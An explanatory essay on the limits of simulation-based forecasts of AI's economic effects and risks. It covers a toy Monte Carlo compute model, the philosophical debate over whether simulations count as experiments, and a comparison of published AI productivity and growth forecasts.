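# What simulation-based forecasts can and cannot establish about AI's economic effects and risks

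## What a simulation forecast contains and what people claim from it

A computer simulation calculates, step by step, what a model implies. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) defines a model as a representation of some portion of the world in a form that people can readily manipulate. Here, a model consists of equations or rules and the numbers put into them. Computer simulation began in meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), and most of the natural and social sciences now use it. Researchers also use it to forecast how artificial intelligence will affect economic growth and employment, how much computing power it will use, when it will reach given abilities, and how much damage people could do with it.

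Simulation-based forecasts often reach the public as a single figure, such as "a 30% chance by 2030". The figure is derived from assumptions, and if one of them is false, the figure can be wrong even when the derivation has no errors. To judge the figure, readers first need to know what went into it and what kind of claim it is meant to support.

### A toy forecast

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the computing power behind the largest AI training run will pass some threshold. All the numbers here are invented. The level at the end of 2025 is 10 units, the threshold is 500 units, and the level grows by a factor *g* every year. The whole model is one equation:

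level next year = *g* × level this year

The equation is a structural assumption, a choice about which factors a model contains and which equations link them. This one leaves out any slowdown in growth, shortages of money or electricity, and government intervention. The starting level, the threshold and *g* are inputs.

With *g* fixed at 2, the level doubles each year, from 20 at the end of 2026 to 320 at the end of 2030, and passes the threshold of 500 during 2031. A run is one pass through the calculation with one set of input values. This run also describes a scenario, which is one set of assumptions followed to its consequences with no probability attached. The forecaster can therefore say only that, under these assumptions, the level does not pass the threshold by the end of 2030.

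Suppose the forecaster is unsure about growth and thinks any value of *g* between 1.5 and 2.5 is equally likely. This is an input distribution, meaning a range of values for an uncertain input with a probability for each part of the range. A program picks a random value of *g* from the range, calculates the level year by year, records the year it passes 500, then repeats with a new value. A Monte Carlo simulation consists of many such runs and a summary of their results. The recorded years form the output distribution. In the toy model, no run crosses 500 before 2030, about 31% have crossed by the end of 2030, 58% by the end of 2031, 75% by the end of 2032, and all of them by the end of 2035.

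In this case, algebra alone can produce the "30% chance by 2030". For the level to grow 50-fold in five years, *g* must be at least 2.187, and 31.3% of the range from 1.5 to 2.5 lies above that. The random draws only approximate this share, and with 1,000 runs the program would usually print something between 28% and 34%. More runs would bring the result closer to 31.3%, but they would not show that 1.5 to 2.5 was the right range.

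The following table shows how much depends on that range. Every row has the same starting level, threshold and central growth rate of 2.

| What the forecaster assumes about yearly growth | Share of runs past the threshold by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| Exactly 2 | 0% |
| Between 1.8 and 2.2, all values equally likely | 3% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5, all values equally likely | 31% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5, values near 2 more likely (a triangular distribution) | 20% |
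| Between 1 and 3, all values equally likely | 41% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5, all values equally likely, with a fresh draw every year | about 6% |

The last row differs from the third only in structure. If a run keeps one growth rate throughout, a high draw compounds for five years. If the program draws a new rate each year, high and low years mostly cancel, so few runs reach the threshold. A reader who hears only "30%" cannot tell which method the forecaster chose.

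### The simulations used for AI

Published models come in several families and have more equations and inputs than the toy model. The family most similar to the toy is the compute projection, which forecasts how much computing power AI developers will use. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) assumed that total compute would grow by a median of 4.1x a year, with random noise added, and divided it among AI systems of different sizes. They then counted, across 1,000 runs, how many systems would exceed the thresholds regulators have written into law.

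Growth and labour-market models simulate how automation affects output, investment, wages or jobs. One of them, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), combines a compute-based model of AI development, a framework for automation and a model of economic growth.

Timeline simulations forecast when AI systems will reach particular abilities. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) covers milestones from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. It builds on the trend in time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, presents a similar but much smaller model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model.

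Risk models break a harm into factors and then combine them. For cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attempt.

In an agent-based simulation, each simulated individual follows its own local rule, with no overall equation, and the modeller watches what pattern results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Thomas Schelling's 1971 segregation model as its example. Schelling took squares of two colours on a chessboard, gave each a rule about having similar neighbours, and found that mild rules as well as strict ones left the board fully segregated.

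The input distributions in these models often rest on judgement. METR describes its parameter assumptions as "basically educated guesses", drawn from other timeline models and from asking around, and the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* comes with a warning that only some of its values are based on data. A probability computed from such models therefore partly reflects what their builders already believed, though that is no reason to discard the models.

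### Five kinds of claim

The most modest claim to draw from a simulation is a conditional one, that a result follows if certain assumptions hold. For example, nothing that happens in 2031 can refute the claim "If the level starts at 10 and doubles every year, it passes 500 in 2031." Events can only show that the level didn't start at 10 or didn't double every year. METR's main result is also conditional, stating that at current rates of compute growth and algorithmic progress, the median run reaches 99% automation of AI research and development in 2032. A headline that leaves out the condition changes the claim.

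Simulations also support claims about which input matters most. These claims come from sensitivity analysis, which means changing inputs or equations to see how far the result moves. Lowering the toy model's threshold to 400 or raising it to 600 leaves the crossing in 2031 when growth is 2x a year, while raising growth from 1.5x to 2.5x moves the crossing from 2035 to 2030, so growth matters more, at least over those ranges. The two inputs that delay the date most in METR's model are how quickly further software improvement gets harder and how much extra capability it takes to automate a given share of the work. Such a ranking applies only to the model and the ranges its builder tried. It doesn't establish whether the same factors matter most in the world, and it can't include a factor the modeller left out.

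To show that an outcome is possible, you need only one run in which it happens and some reason to think that run's assumptions could all be true together. Schelling's result is of this type, and so is the observation in the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that, once AI can do all AI research, some runs reach superintelligence within months while in others the acceleration fizzles out. These runs show that the model's assumptions allow both outcomes, but the probability of each depends on the input distributions.

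A forecast claim is an unconditional claim about what will happen, or how probable it is. For example, Kumar and Manning estimate with 90% confidence that between 103 and 306 AI systems trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations will exist by the end of 2028. (A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, and 10^25 of them is a threshold in the EU's AI Act.) To turn a conditional claim into a forecast, forecasters have to judge that its assumptions are close enough to true, and they seldom show that judgement separately. One of the AI Futures modellers does. With his inputs, the model gave a median date of late 2030, but his own forecast was mid-2032. He added the time mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for possible data shortages, which the model leaves out.

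Policy claims are about what an intervention would change in the world. In the toy model, a rule that capped growth at 2x a year would cut the chance of a crossing by 2030 from 31% to zero. That result is simple arithmetic within the model, but applying it to a real rule also requires that developers comply and do not respond in some way the equation leaves out. Kumar and Manning compare two ways of setting a regulatory threshold. A fixed threshold would cover more new systems each year, while one set relative to the largest training run so far would cover a median of 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. They also note that regulation might make companies less willing to release systems that fall under it. Their projection has no term for that response, so the policy comparison is less well supported than the counts it is based on.

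The five need different support, and the sections that follow take up what each requires.

### Verification, model calibration and validation

Verification means checking that the program correctly implements the model. For the toy model, algebra gives the right answer, 31.3%. If a programmer miscounted and let the level grow six times by the end of 2030 instead of five, the program would print about 58%, and comparing that with the algebra would expose the mistake. The right answer for a large simulation is rarely known, so programmers test the program on simpler problems with known solutions. The National Research Council cautions that even a long series of passed tests cannot prove that a complex program is free of errors.

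Model calibration is choosing a model's input values so that it matches known data. Suppose the recorded level was 2.5 units at the end of 2023 and 10 at the end of 2025. The forecaster chooses a growth rate of 2 because it fits both points exactly. The toy model then reproduces the 2025 level, but this is no evidence in its favour, because the forecaster chose the growth rate to produce that match.

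Evidence for a forecast has to come from outside the simulation. Validation means checking a model, or part of it, against data that its builders did not use. *Validation, Verification, and Calibration* (Mazzotti and Vinci, 2007) states this condition for ecological models, and the US Federal Highway Administration applies it to traffic models. With growth between 1.5 and 2.5, the toy model implies a level between 15 and 25 at the end of 2026. A measured level of 12 would count against the model, while 19 would fit it and a world in which growth stops in 2028 equally well. Nearly all forecasts of advanced AI also concern conditions unlike those already observed, and the National Research Council warns that the errors found under familiar conditions may be a poor guide to the errors under new ones.

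Forecasters who cannot wait for new data may run a backtest, which compares a model's predictions for a past period, whether made at the time or afterwards, with what happened. A backtest works only if the effect being studied was present in that period. METR thinks a backtest of its own model is probably infeasible, because AI automated very little AI research before 2025.

People use these words differently. In the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), the British government's guidance for its analysts, validation means that an analysis suits its users and its purpose, so a model could pass without anyone having compared it with new data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two criticisms of the terms. Naomi Oreskes and colleagues object that "validity" properly belongs to logical arguments and breeds overconfidence when people apply it to simulations. Eric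 Winsberg argues that verification and validation are harder to separate than textbooks suggest, since modellers often choose equations partly because a computer can handle them. The toy model is simple enough to avoid that difficulty. When someone calls a bigger model "validated", it helps to ask which output was compared with which data.

### The calibration of a forecaster

"Calibration" also has a second meaning, which is easily confused with the first. A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the events to which she gives a 30% chance happen. The toy model can fit its 2023 and 2025 data points exactly, and so be calibrated in the first sense, while its 31% is still far from any real-world frequency. The outcome in 2030 won't settle whether the model is calibrated in the second sense, because a 31% forecast is compatible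 with either a crossing or no crossing, and testing this kind of calibration requires many forecasts.

Kumar and Manning applied their model to the years 2020 to 2023 and compared 24 historical counts of AI systems with its 90% intervals. All 24 fell inside, although a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect two or three misses. They take this as considerable evidence that their intervals for the coming years will hold, but it is weaker than it looks. Four of the 24 counts were zero, with intervals from zero to zero, and many of the others overlap, because a system above the highest threshold is also above the lower ones. They had also fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the years they tested it on, so counts from 2025 onwards are a fairer test.

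## Why running a simulation is reasoning from assumptions, not an experiment

*Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments* (Beisbart and Norton, 2012) argues that a Monte Carlo simulation is a long and complicated argument, which can give knowledge of the world only if such knowledge went into its assumptions. On this view, the 1,000 runs behind Kumar and Manning's compute projection are not observations and provide no new evidence for it. Scientists often call simulations "computer experiments", and running one can feel like doing an experiment because the modeller sets the starting conditions, starts the program and waits for a result that may surprise her.

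### Two ways to learn about the world

Their indirect argument is by elimination. They argue that a simulation could give people knowledge of the world in only two ways, discovery and inference. Discovery requires contact with the thing under study. An observer watches it, or an experimenter interferes with it and watches how it reacts. Robert Millikan, for example, found the charge of an electron by suspending charged oil drops in an electric field, and his answer depended on what the drops did. Inference makes no new contact with the world and works from what people already know or assume. If the premises of a reliable inference are true, its conclusion must be true, as in a deduction, or at least very probable.

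Experiment and reasoning from assumptions are the only two options, because a method either depends on contact with the world or doesn't. The philosopher James Robert Brown has proposed that thought experiments can work through a kind of direct perception of the laws of nature. Beisbart and Norton reject this explanation for simulations, since every step is a simple operation that a patient person could check.

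A Monte Carlo simulation is still reasoning from assumptions, even when its random numbers come from a physical device such as a roulette wheel or a Geiger counter. Reading a Geiger counter is an observation of the world, but the modeller uses it only to get numbers with a distribution she already knows. She could replace it with a roulette wheel, or with a formula that produces random-looking numbers, and get about the same result. Millikan could not have replaced his electrons, because he was trying to learn about them. When the program in the toy forecast draws a growth rate of 2.3, it takes that number from a range the forecaster typed in, not from a measurement of growth.

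### What the computer does: estimating π/4

Beisbart and Norton also argue for their view directly, by analysing a simulation that estimates π/4, the area of a quarter of a circle with radius 1 (about 0.7854). At a horizontal distance *x* from the centre, the quarter circle has a height of √(1 − *x*²), so its area equals the average height between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1. The program picks random values of *x*, calculates the height at each and takes the average.

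The random numbers come from a formula. To get the next number, the program multiplies the previous one by 1,664,525, adds 1,013,904,223 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 2^32. It then divides each number by 2^32 to get a value between 0 and 1. The whole sequence follows from the seed, the number the modeller starts with.

| Random numbers used | Estimate with seed 0 | Estimate with seed 1 |
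|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8163 | 0.7733 |
| 1,000 | 0.7959 | 0.7749 |
| 10,000 | 0.7851 | 0.7875 |

The estimates close in on 0.7854, though not steadily. With seed 1, going from 100 numbers to 1,000 hardly helped.

All of this is arithmetic, and arithmetic alone yields only the average of some heights. To conclude anything about π/4, someone has to add a second-level argument, which is an argument about the calculation itself. For seed 0 and 10,000 numbers, Beisbart and Norton give it three premises:

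- P1: The 10,000 random numbers are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.
- P2: Averaging the heights at those points gives 0.785052.
- P3: If a set of numbers is large and uniformly distributed, the average height is very probably close to π/4.

It follows that π/4 is very probably close to 0.785052. Statistical tests of the random number generator support P1. P2 depends on the computer working properly, and mathematicians have proved P3 for well-behaved functions.

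A simulation of something in the world has the same two levels, but some of its premises are claims about that thing. Beisbart and Norton's example is a pollen grain jittering in a liquid. One premise is that the grain starts at position 0. Another 1,000 premises, one for each time step, set the grain's next position to its present position plus a random step from a given distribution. Adding the steps gives its final position in that run. The second-level argument then uses the average of many runs to estimate the grain's expected position.

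The toy forecast has this form too. Its premises are the starting level, the growth equation and the range for *g*. About 31% of runs cross the threshold, and the second-level argument supports only the step from that share to the probability that these premises imply. The calculation would be just as correct if all three premises were false.

*How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?* (Beisbart, 2012) argues that the same is true of simulations without random numbers. Its example is a piece of gum hanging from the ceiling on a thread, driven by a periodic push and slowed by friction. From the gum's position and speed at one moment, the program calculates its position and speed a moment later, and repeats this many times. Because the computer rounds its numbers, we can conclude only that the gum is approximately where the output puts it.

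Beisbart proposes a standard form for stating a simulation's result, "if the premises hold, the conclusion holds." Someone who runs the simulation need not believe the premises or the conclusion. He also explains that people tend to leave out premises they consider beyond dispute, so a scientist who thinks this of all her premises may say only that simulations have shown the conclusion. This does little harm when the simulation is of a swinging piece of gum. In AI forecasts, the disagreement is usually about the premises, and leaving them out hides it.

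Modellers often use premises they know to be false. Cosmologists, for instance, simulate the distribution of matter with particles that do not exist. Beisbart suggests reading the premise as a claim that real matter behaves as if it consisted of such particles. Similarly, nobody believes that computing power grows by exactly the same factor every year. The toy forecast needs only the premise that it grows roughly as if it did, but this is still a claim about the world, and running the program gives no reason to believe it.

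Something can be an argument even if no human could follow it from start to finish, and mathematicians already use such arguments. Thomas Hales's proof of Kepler's conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, used a computer to solve about 100,000 separate problems. It is still a proof, even though twelve referees could not confirm after four years that all of it was correct.

In *Are computer simulations experiments?*, Beisbart (2017) imagines a mathematical genius who can carry out any program in her head within milliseconds and who makes the same kinds of error as a computer. Scientists could use her answers for the same purposes as a computer's output, and they would have the same worries about them, yet she has done no experiment. So even if computer simulations were experiments in some sense, that would not be why they can produce knowledge.

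### How an argument can teach something new

Running a simulation can teach people something even when its assumptions already imply the result, because people don't know everything that follows from what they believe. Anyone who accepts the toy forecast's assumptions must also accept a 31% chance of a crossing by the end of 2030, but few would guess that figure without doing the calculation. Fewer still would guess that drawing a new growth rate every year cuts it to about 6%.

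Simulations can produce much bigger surprises. Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, describes one from Avida, a program in which self-copying "digital organisms" compete for computer memory. Researchers wanted to study a population that could not adapt, so they ran a copy of each new mutant in a separate test environment and killed those with beneficial mutations. The population kept adapting because the organisms had evolved a way to detect the test environment and performed worse there, so they were not killed. The researchers had not intended this, but it followed from the rules they had written.

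In *Sugarscape*, another of Parke's examples, simulated agents move around a grid and collect sugar according to a few simple rules. The migration patterns and wealth distributions that emerge look like those of real societies. Joshua Epstein, who created the model, was surprised that such simple rules are enough to produce these patterns, though he finds the patterns themselves unsurprising.

These findings about models are discoveries in the everyday sense, though not in Beisbart and Norton's sense. They can lead to knowledge of the world if the premises are good enough. In Beisbart's example of a weather forecast, if the inputs match today's conditions and the equations capture how weather develops, the output can amount to knowledge of tomorrow's weather, even though the computer has only derived consequences from them. But the forecaster still has to show, through validation, that the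 premises are true or close enough to the truth.

A simulation also cannot refute its own assumptions. Beisbart gives the example of Albert Michelson and Edward Morley, who tried in the 1880s to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists then thought carried light. Their set-up did not determine the result in advance, and the result was evidence against a belief that many physicists held. A programmer simulating the experiment would first have had to assume, at least implicitly, either that the earth moves relative to the ether or that it does not, and that choice would have determined the output.

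In the same way, no run of the toy forecast could show growth stopping in 2028, because the equation makes the level grow every year. A simulation can still help expose a false assumption. If a cosmologist's simulated universe looks nothing like the real one, something she assumed must be wrong. Without astronomers' observations of the real universe, she would have no reason to reject the simulated one.

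### Sampling error and error in the assumptions

A Monte Carlo result can be wrong in two ways. The program uses a limited number of random draws, so its result will differ a little from what the assumptions exactly imply, which is called sampling error. The assumptions may also be wrong about the world, in which case even a perfect calculation gives a wrong forecast.

Sampling error is easy to estimate and cheap to reduce. Beisbart and Norton consider the task of adding up all the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000. Someone who draws just 10,000 of them at random and scales up their sum will probably land within 1.15% of the right answer. When the result is the share of runs in which something happens, statisticians measure the typical sampling error with the standard error:

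standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)

Here *p* is the probability that the assumptions imply and *N* is the number of independent runs. If *p* is 20% and *N* is 10,000, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/10,000) = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the simulation's result will be within two standard errors of 20%, which is between 19.2% and 20.8%.

| Number of runs | Standard error (percentage points) | Where about 95% of results fall |
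|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 12% to 28% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 17.5% to 22.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 19.2% to 20.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 19.9% to 20.1% |

More runs shrink only this kind of error. The toy forecast gives about 20% or about 31%, depending on whether growth rates near 2 are more likely than the rest. The gap between these two answers is almost 30 times the standard error with 10,000 runs and almost 300 times with a million, because only the standard error shrinks.

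A statement such as "20%, plus or minus 0.8 points, from 10,000 runs" is therefore easy to misread. The 0.8 measures how closely the program has calculated what the assumptions imply, not how far the assumptions may be from the truth. In the toy forecast, algebra gives the answer with no sampling error, but the algebra is not evidence about AI training runs.

### When the inputs are personal judgements

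Many inputs to AI forecasts are judgements, such as METR's "educated guesses". A simulation that uses them is still an argument, but some of its premises express what a person believes. A forecaster who enters a range of 1.5 to 2.5, with all values equally likely, is recording how confident she is in different growth rates. If she also accepts the equation, her beliefs together imply that she should be 31% confident in a crossing by the end of 2030, which is the figure the simulation produces.

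This can be useful to know because people's beliefs are sometimes inconsistent. Suppose that before running the program she would have put the chance of a crossing at 10%. Now she has to revise at least one belief. Perhaps growth above 2.2x a year is less likely than she thought, the equation should include a slowdown, or 10% was too low. She can learn from the simulation that her beliefs conflict, but not which one to give up. The AI Futures modeller whose own forecast was later than his model's median had this kind of conflict.

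The same program gives 3% for forecasters who enter a narrower range for growth and 41% for those who enter a wider one, and neither group has miscalculated. They disagree about growth, and only information about growth can settle that disagreement. If several experts each supply a different input, the output may not match what any one of them believes.

Such a forecast involves two kinds of probability. In Beisbart and Norton's account, the "very probably" in premise P3 is objective and concerns how often random numbers fall in a given range. The forecaster's 31% is a degree of belief. Her full result is that her assumptions very probably imply a probability of about 31%. The "very probably" is guaranteed by the mathematics, but the 31% is only as well supported as her views about growth. If she took her range from measured growth rates, those measurements give the output some support, to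 the extent that past growth is a guide to future growth.

### The case for calling simulations experiments

Several philosophers give simulations a higher standing than reasoning from assumptions. Their views differ a good deal, but under all of them a forecast still needs evidence about the world.

Michael Dietrich points out that Monte Carlo simulations are built like controlled experiments. The researcher varies some quantities, holds others fixed and records what happens to the rest. He also reports that geneticists who used these simulations saw them as much the same as ordinary experiments. Beisbart and Norton accept the resemblance but reply that an experimenter sets up her conditions in reality, while a modeller sets them up only in a model. For example, changing *g* from 2 to 2.5 alters the model but has no effect on any data centre.

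Paul Humphreys does not go as far as Dietrich. He calls Monte Carlo simulations "numerical experimentation" and places them between experiment and calculation, because they build up their answer from the paths of individual particles instead of deriving it by abstract inference. Beisbart and Norton agree that modellers and experimenters both generalise from individual cases. But each case in an experiment is an instance of the kind of system under study, while each simulated path is only a stand-in that the program has derived from assumptions about that system. The same is true of a thousand simulated futures of AI, however much they look like a sample.

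According to Wendy Parker, a simulation study is an experiment on the programmed computer. Beisbart doubts this, because people who run simulations do not usually observe the hardware, and on a shared network they may not know which machine ran their program. Even if Parker is right, the experiment would yield knowledge of a computer, and a forecaster would still need all the original assumptions to draw conclusions about the growth of AI.

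Margaret Morrison has argued that the outputs of some simulations should count as measurements. On Beisbart's reading, she suggests that a very indirect causal link connects the output to the system being simulated. He objects that the modeller neither intervenes on that system nor observes it. Forecasts face a further difficulty because the events they predict have not happened yet. Data from a real fluid can link a simulation to that fluid, but events in 2030 cannot affect a program run in 2026, so its output cannot measure them. At most, the output carries information from the past data that went into the program.

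Florian Boge (2019), in *Why computer simulations are not inferences, and in what sense they are experiments*, calls simulations "surrogate experiments", meaning experiments that researchers knowingly carry out on the wrong system, relying on a connection between it and the right one. Beisbart similarly thinks that simulations can model possible experiments, where entering a new starting value stands in for an intervention and reading the output for an observation. The two disagree about whether the stand-in is itself an experiment. For a forecast, that disagreement matters less than the connection Boge mentions, because someone still has to show that the model and the world are connected in the right way.

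Parke, by contrast, argues that experiments are not generally better than simulations. Mary Morgan and others have argued that experiments support stronger conclusions because what is studied in the laboratory is made of the same material as what is outside it. Parke answers with Richard Lenski's long-running experiment, in which twelve populations of *E. coli* bacteria have evolved in flasks since 1988. Biologists have used these populations to explain high mutation rates in wild *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, where the close biological relationship matters. They have also used them to explain bursts of rapid change in the fossil record, where the organisms' material matters much less. Both inferences come from the same experiment, so knowing that a study is an experiment isn't enough to judge how good its inferences are.

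In *The Philosophy of Simulation*, Frigg and Reiss also see little that is special about simulations here. Researchers who study any stand-in have to transfer their conclusions about it to the system they care about. A clinical trial requires this transfer too, from a small group of patients to everyone else. Unlike in a simulation, though, the patients are real people whose reactions the researchers did not specify beforehand.

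Parke accepts that empirical data are fundamental, and that people can build reliable simulations because observation and experiment have already taught them enough. Chemists understand bonds well enough to simulate how swapping one atom for another changes the angles in a familiar molecule, and a laboratory test would not give them a better answer. With a new combination of drugs, whose effects on the body are poorly understood, she thinks it makes more sense to trust tests on mice or human volunteers than a simulated body. A forecast of advanced AI that depends on guessed inputs and untried conditions is much more like the drug case, except that no one can run an equivalent trial in advance.

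## Finding the premises that already contain the conclusion

Since a simulation is an argument, the first check on a forecast is to write it out as numbered premises and a conclusion, then find which premise the conclusion depends on. One way is to change one premise at a time, keep the rest, and see whether the conclusion still follows. In the toy forecast, the range for yearly growth starts at 1.5, so the level must eventually pass any threshold. A forecaster who announced that all 1,000 runs eventually cross the threshold would only be restating her range. She can use the runs to estimate when the crossing would come if the range is right, but not to establish whether it will come.

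Published forecasts are harder to analyze because they have more premises, and the important one may be hidden in a definition. A forecast that anyone can redo on a pocket calculator is a useful place to start.

### One formula and two forecasts

Total factor productivity (TFP) is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper that first circulated in 2024, estimates AI's effect on TFP with a version of Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten:

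TFP gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

The formula Acemoglu uses multiplies AI's cost savings on the affected tasks by those tasks' share of the economy. If AI cuts costs by 15% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy, for example, total factor productivity rises by 0.75%. Acemoglu applies the formula only to the next decade. He explained in Project Syndicate that most economic effects over that period must come from existing technologies and improvements to them.

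To fill in the formula, he splits each factor in two. Written as an argument, his forecast looks like this:

1. Tasks that AI could do or speed up ("exposed" tasks) make up 20% of GDP.
2. Using AI will pay off in 23% of them.
3. Where firms use AI, it cuts labour costs by 27%.
4. Labour accounts for 53.5% of the value added in exposed tasks.
5. AI raises productivity only by making existing tasks cheaper.

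Conclusion: TFP rises by 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) use the same formula and get 0.68 points a year, about ten times as much. The first three columns of figures below come from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. The last column shows how much of the gap each input accounts for.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Share of the gap |
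|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% |
| Exposed tasks in which AI pays off | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% |
| Labour's share of value added | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 | |

Because the inputs multiply, the last column compares the logarithms of the ratios, which add up. Changing one input at a time ranks the inputs in the same order. If Acemoglu had used 60% for exposure and kept everything else the same, his ten-year gain would have been 2.0% instead of 0.66%. Changing only the saving on labour costs would have given 0.98%.

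So nearly half of the disagreement is about what counts as exposed. Acemoglu's 20% comes from a study by Eloundou and colleagues, who asked whether AI could greatly reduce the time tasks take. Aghion and Bunel take their 60% from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that work requires. The 60% is a share of tasks, and Aghion and Bunel assume that the share of GDP is similar. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), a later forecast built on the same two factors, uses a third definition, counting a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. Comparing these definitions is a good first step in choosing between 0.07 and 0.68.

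The second input is easier to check against events. Both forecasts rely on a study by Svanberg and colleagues, who found that using AI at current costs would pay off for US firms in 23% of the computer vision tasks it could do. Acemoglu keeps the 23% figure, but Aghion and Bunel object that this assumes AI will get no cheaper in ten years. The share rises to about 50% if costs fall by 22% a year, as computing costs recently have, and to about 80% if they fall by 50% a year.

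The cost savings come from experiments with small groups of workers. Acemoglu's 27% matches the average of a 40% gain for analysts and a 14% gain for customer-service workers in their first month with an AI assistant. Aghion and Bunel use the 25% gain that the customer-service workers reached later, and add a study of programmers, who gained 55.8%. Acemoglu had left out the programmers because their task was too narrow.

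Aghion and Bunel also give a range for each of the first three inputs. Together these ranges produce forecasts from 0.07 points a year, which is Acemoglu's forecast, to 1.24. They call 0.68 a median estimate, but it is the product of their preferred values, and their values for exposure and savings on labour costs are at or near the top of their ranges. Drawing each input evenly and independently from its range would give an average of about 0.43.

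Both papers share premise 5, and changing the inputs does not affect it. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that their estimate may be too low because they leave out AI's effect on research and new ideas. They add that it may also be too high because a few large firms dominate the supply of data and computing power. The Effective Altruism Forum post *contra acemoglu on ai* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but then excludes the most important channels.

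Premise 5 limits how much growth the formula can produce. If AI could do every task in the economy and cut labour costs to zero, then with a labour share of 57%, the formula would give a gain of 57% over ten years, or 4.6% a year. (This is not a forecast, because the formula is an approximation for small changes.) No possible inputs could produce growth of 20% or 30% a year, so anyone who cites the formula as evidence against such growth is relying on premise 5.

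AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* traces the differences among growth forecasts to disagreement over whether AI's uneven abilities are a temporary problem, whether institutions will slow its use, and whether it can automate innovation itself. The formula has no term for automated innovation, which is one of the main sources of growth in the next model.

### Tool World and Agent World

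*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares two imagined futures between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI systems can do any job on their own and make copies of themselves. Across 1,000 runs of a Monte Carlo simulation, GDP grows on average 3.8 percentage points a year faster in Agent World than in Tool World.

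Both worlds start with the same economy. Output *Y* depends on capital *K*, technology *A* and labour:

Tool World: *Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × *L*)^0.65

Agent World: *Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × (*L* + *ωN*))^0.65

Here *L* is the number of human workers, *N* is the number of AI agents, and *ω* is how many human workers one agent can replace. The two worlds differ in the same way in their research effort *R*:

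Tool World: *R* = (1 + *t*) × *H*

Agent World: *R* = *H* + *qM*

*H* is the number of human researchers, *t* is the boost they get from AI tools, *M* is the number of agents doing research, and *q* is how many human researchers one agent is equivalent to. More research improves technology faster, but each advance makes the next one harder to find.

The number of agents depends on the stock of computing hardware, *C*:

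*N* = *χ* × *C*

The factor *χ* is the number of agents that one unit of hardware can run. Hardware gets 15% cheaper every year, until it costs 1% of its 2025 price. From a "takeoff" year between 2026 and 2030, *χ* also rises as hardware gets cheaper, which stands for AI systems copying and improving themselves. The strength of this effect is *η*:

*χ* now = *χ* at the start × (hardware price in 2025 / hardware price now)^*η*

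These two equations can produce very large numbers of agents. By 2045, hardware costs about 1/26 of its 2025 price. If *η* is 1, each unit of hardware also runs about 26 times as many agents, so the same spending supports about 670 times as many as in 2025. If *η* is 0.1, it supports about 36 times as many.

Sytsma rates the evidence for each input, and the ratings get worse towards the inputs that describe agents.

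| Input | Value or range | Sytsma's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP saved and invested | 20% to 30% | Well-established |
| Yearly fall in hardware prices | 15% | Moderately grounded |
| Boost to researchers from AI tools (*t*) | 0.1 to 0.9 | Weakly grounded |
| Share of GDP spent on computing hardware | 0.3% to 10% | Weakly grounded |
| Workers that one agent can replace (*ω*) | 1 to 10 | Highly speculative |
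| Researchers that one agent is worth (*q*) | 1 to 20 | Highly speculative |
| Agents per unit of hardware (*χ*) | 0.00001 to 0.01 | Highly speculative |
| Takeoff year | 2026 to 2030 | Pure speculation |
| Strength of self-replication (*η*) | 0.1 to 1 | Pure speculation |

The argument then runs as follows:

1. The human population grows by 0.5% to 0.7% a year in both worlds.
2. In Tool World, only people count as workers and researchers. AI multiplies research effort by a fixed factor between 1.1 and 1.9.
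3. In Agent World, an agent is worth at least one worker or researcher and can replace people in any job.
4. The number of agents grows with the stock of computing hardware, which gets cheaper.
5. Agents are safe, and the economy adapts to them without friction.

Conclusion: Agent World's economy grows faster than Tool World's.

### What follows from the definitions

Premises 2 and 3 almost determine the direction of the result. Agent World's workforce is Tool World's workforce plus a term that cannot be negative, and that term grows as hardware accumulates. Sytsma calls the direction "unsurprising" because he defined Tool World as limited by human population growth.

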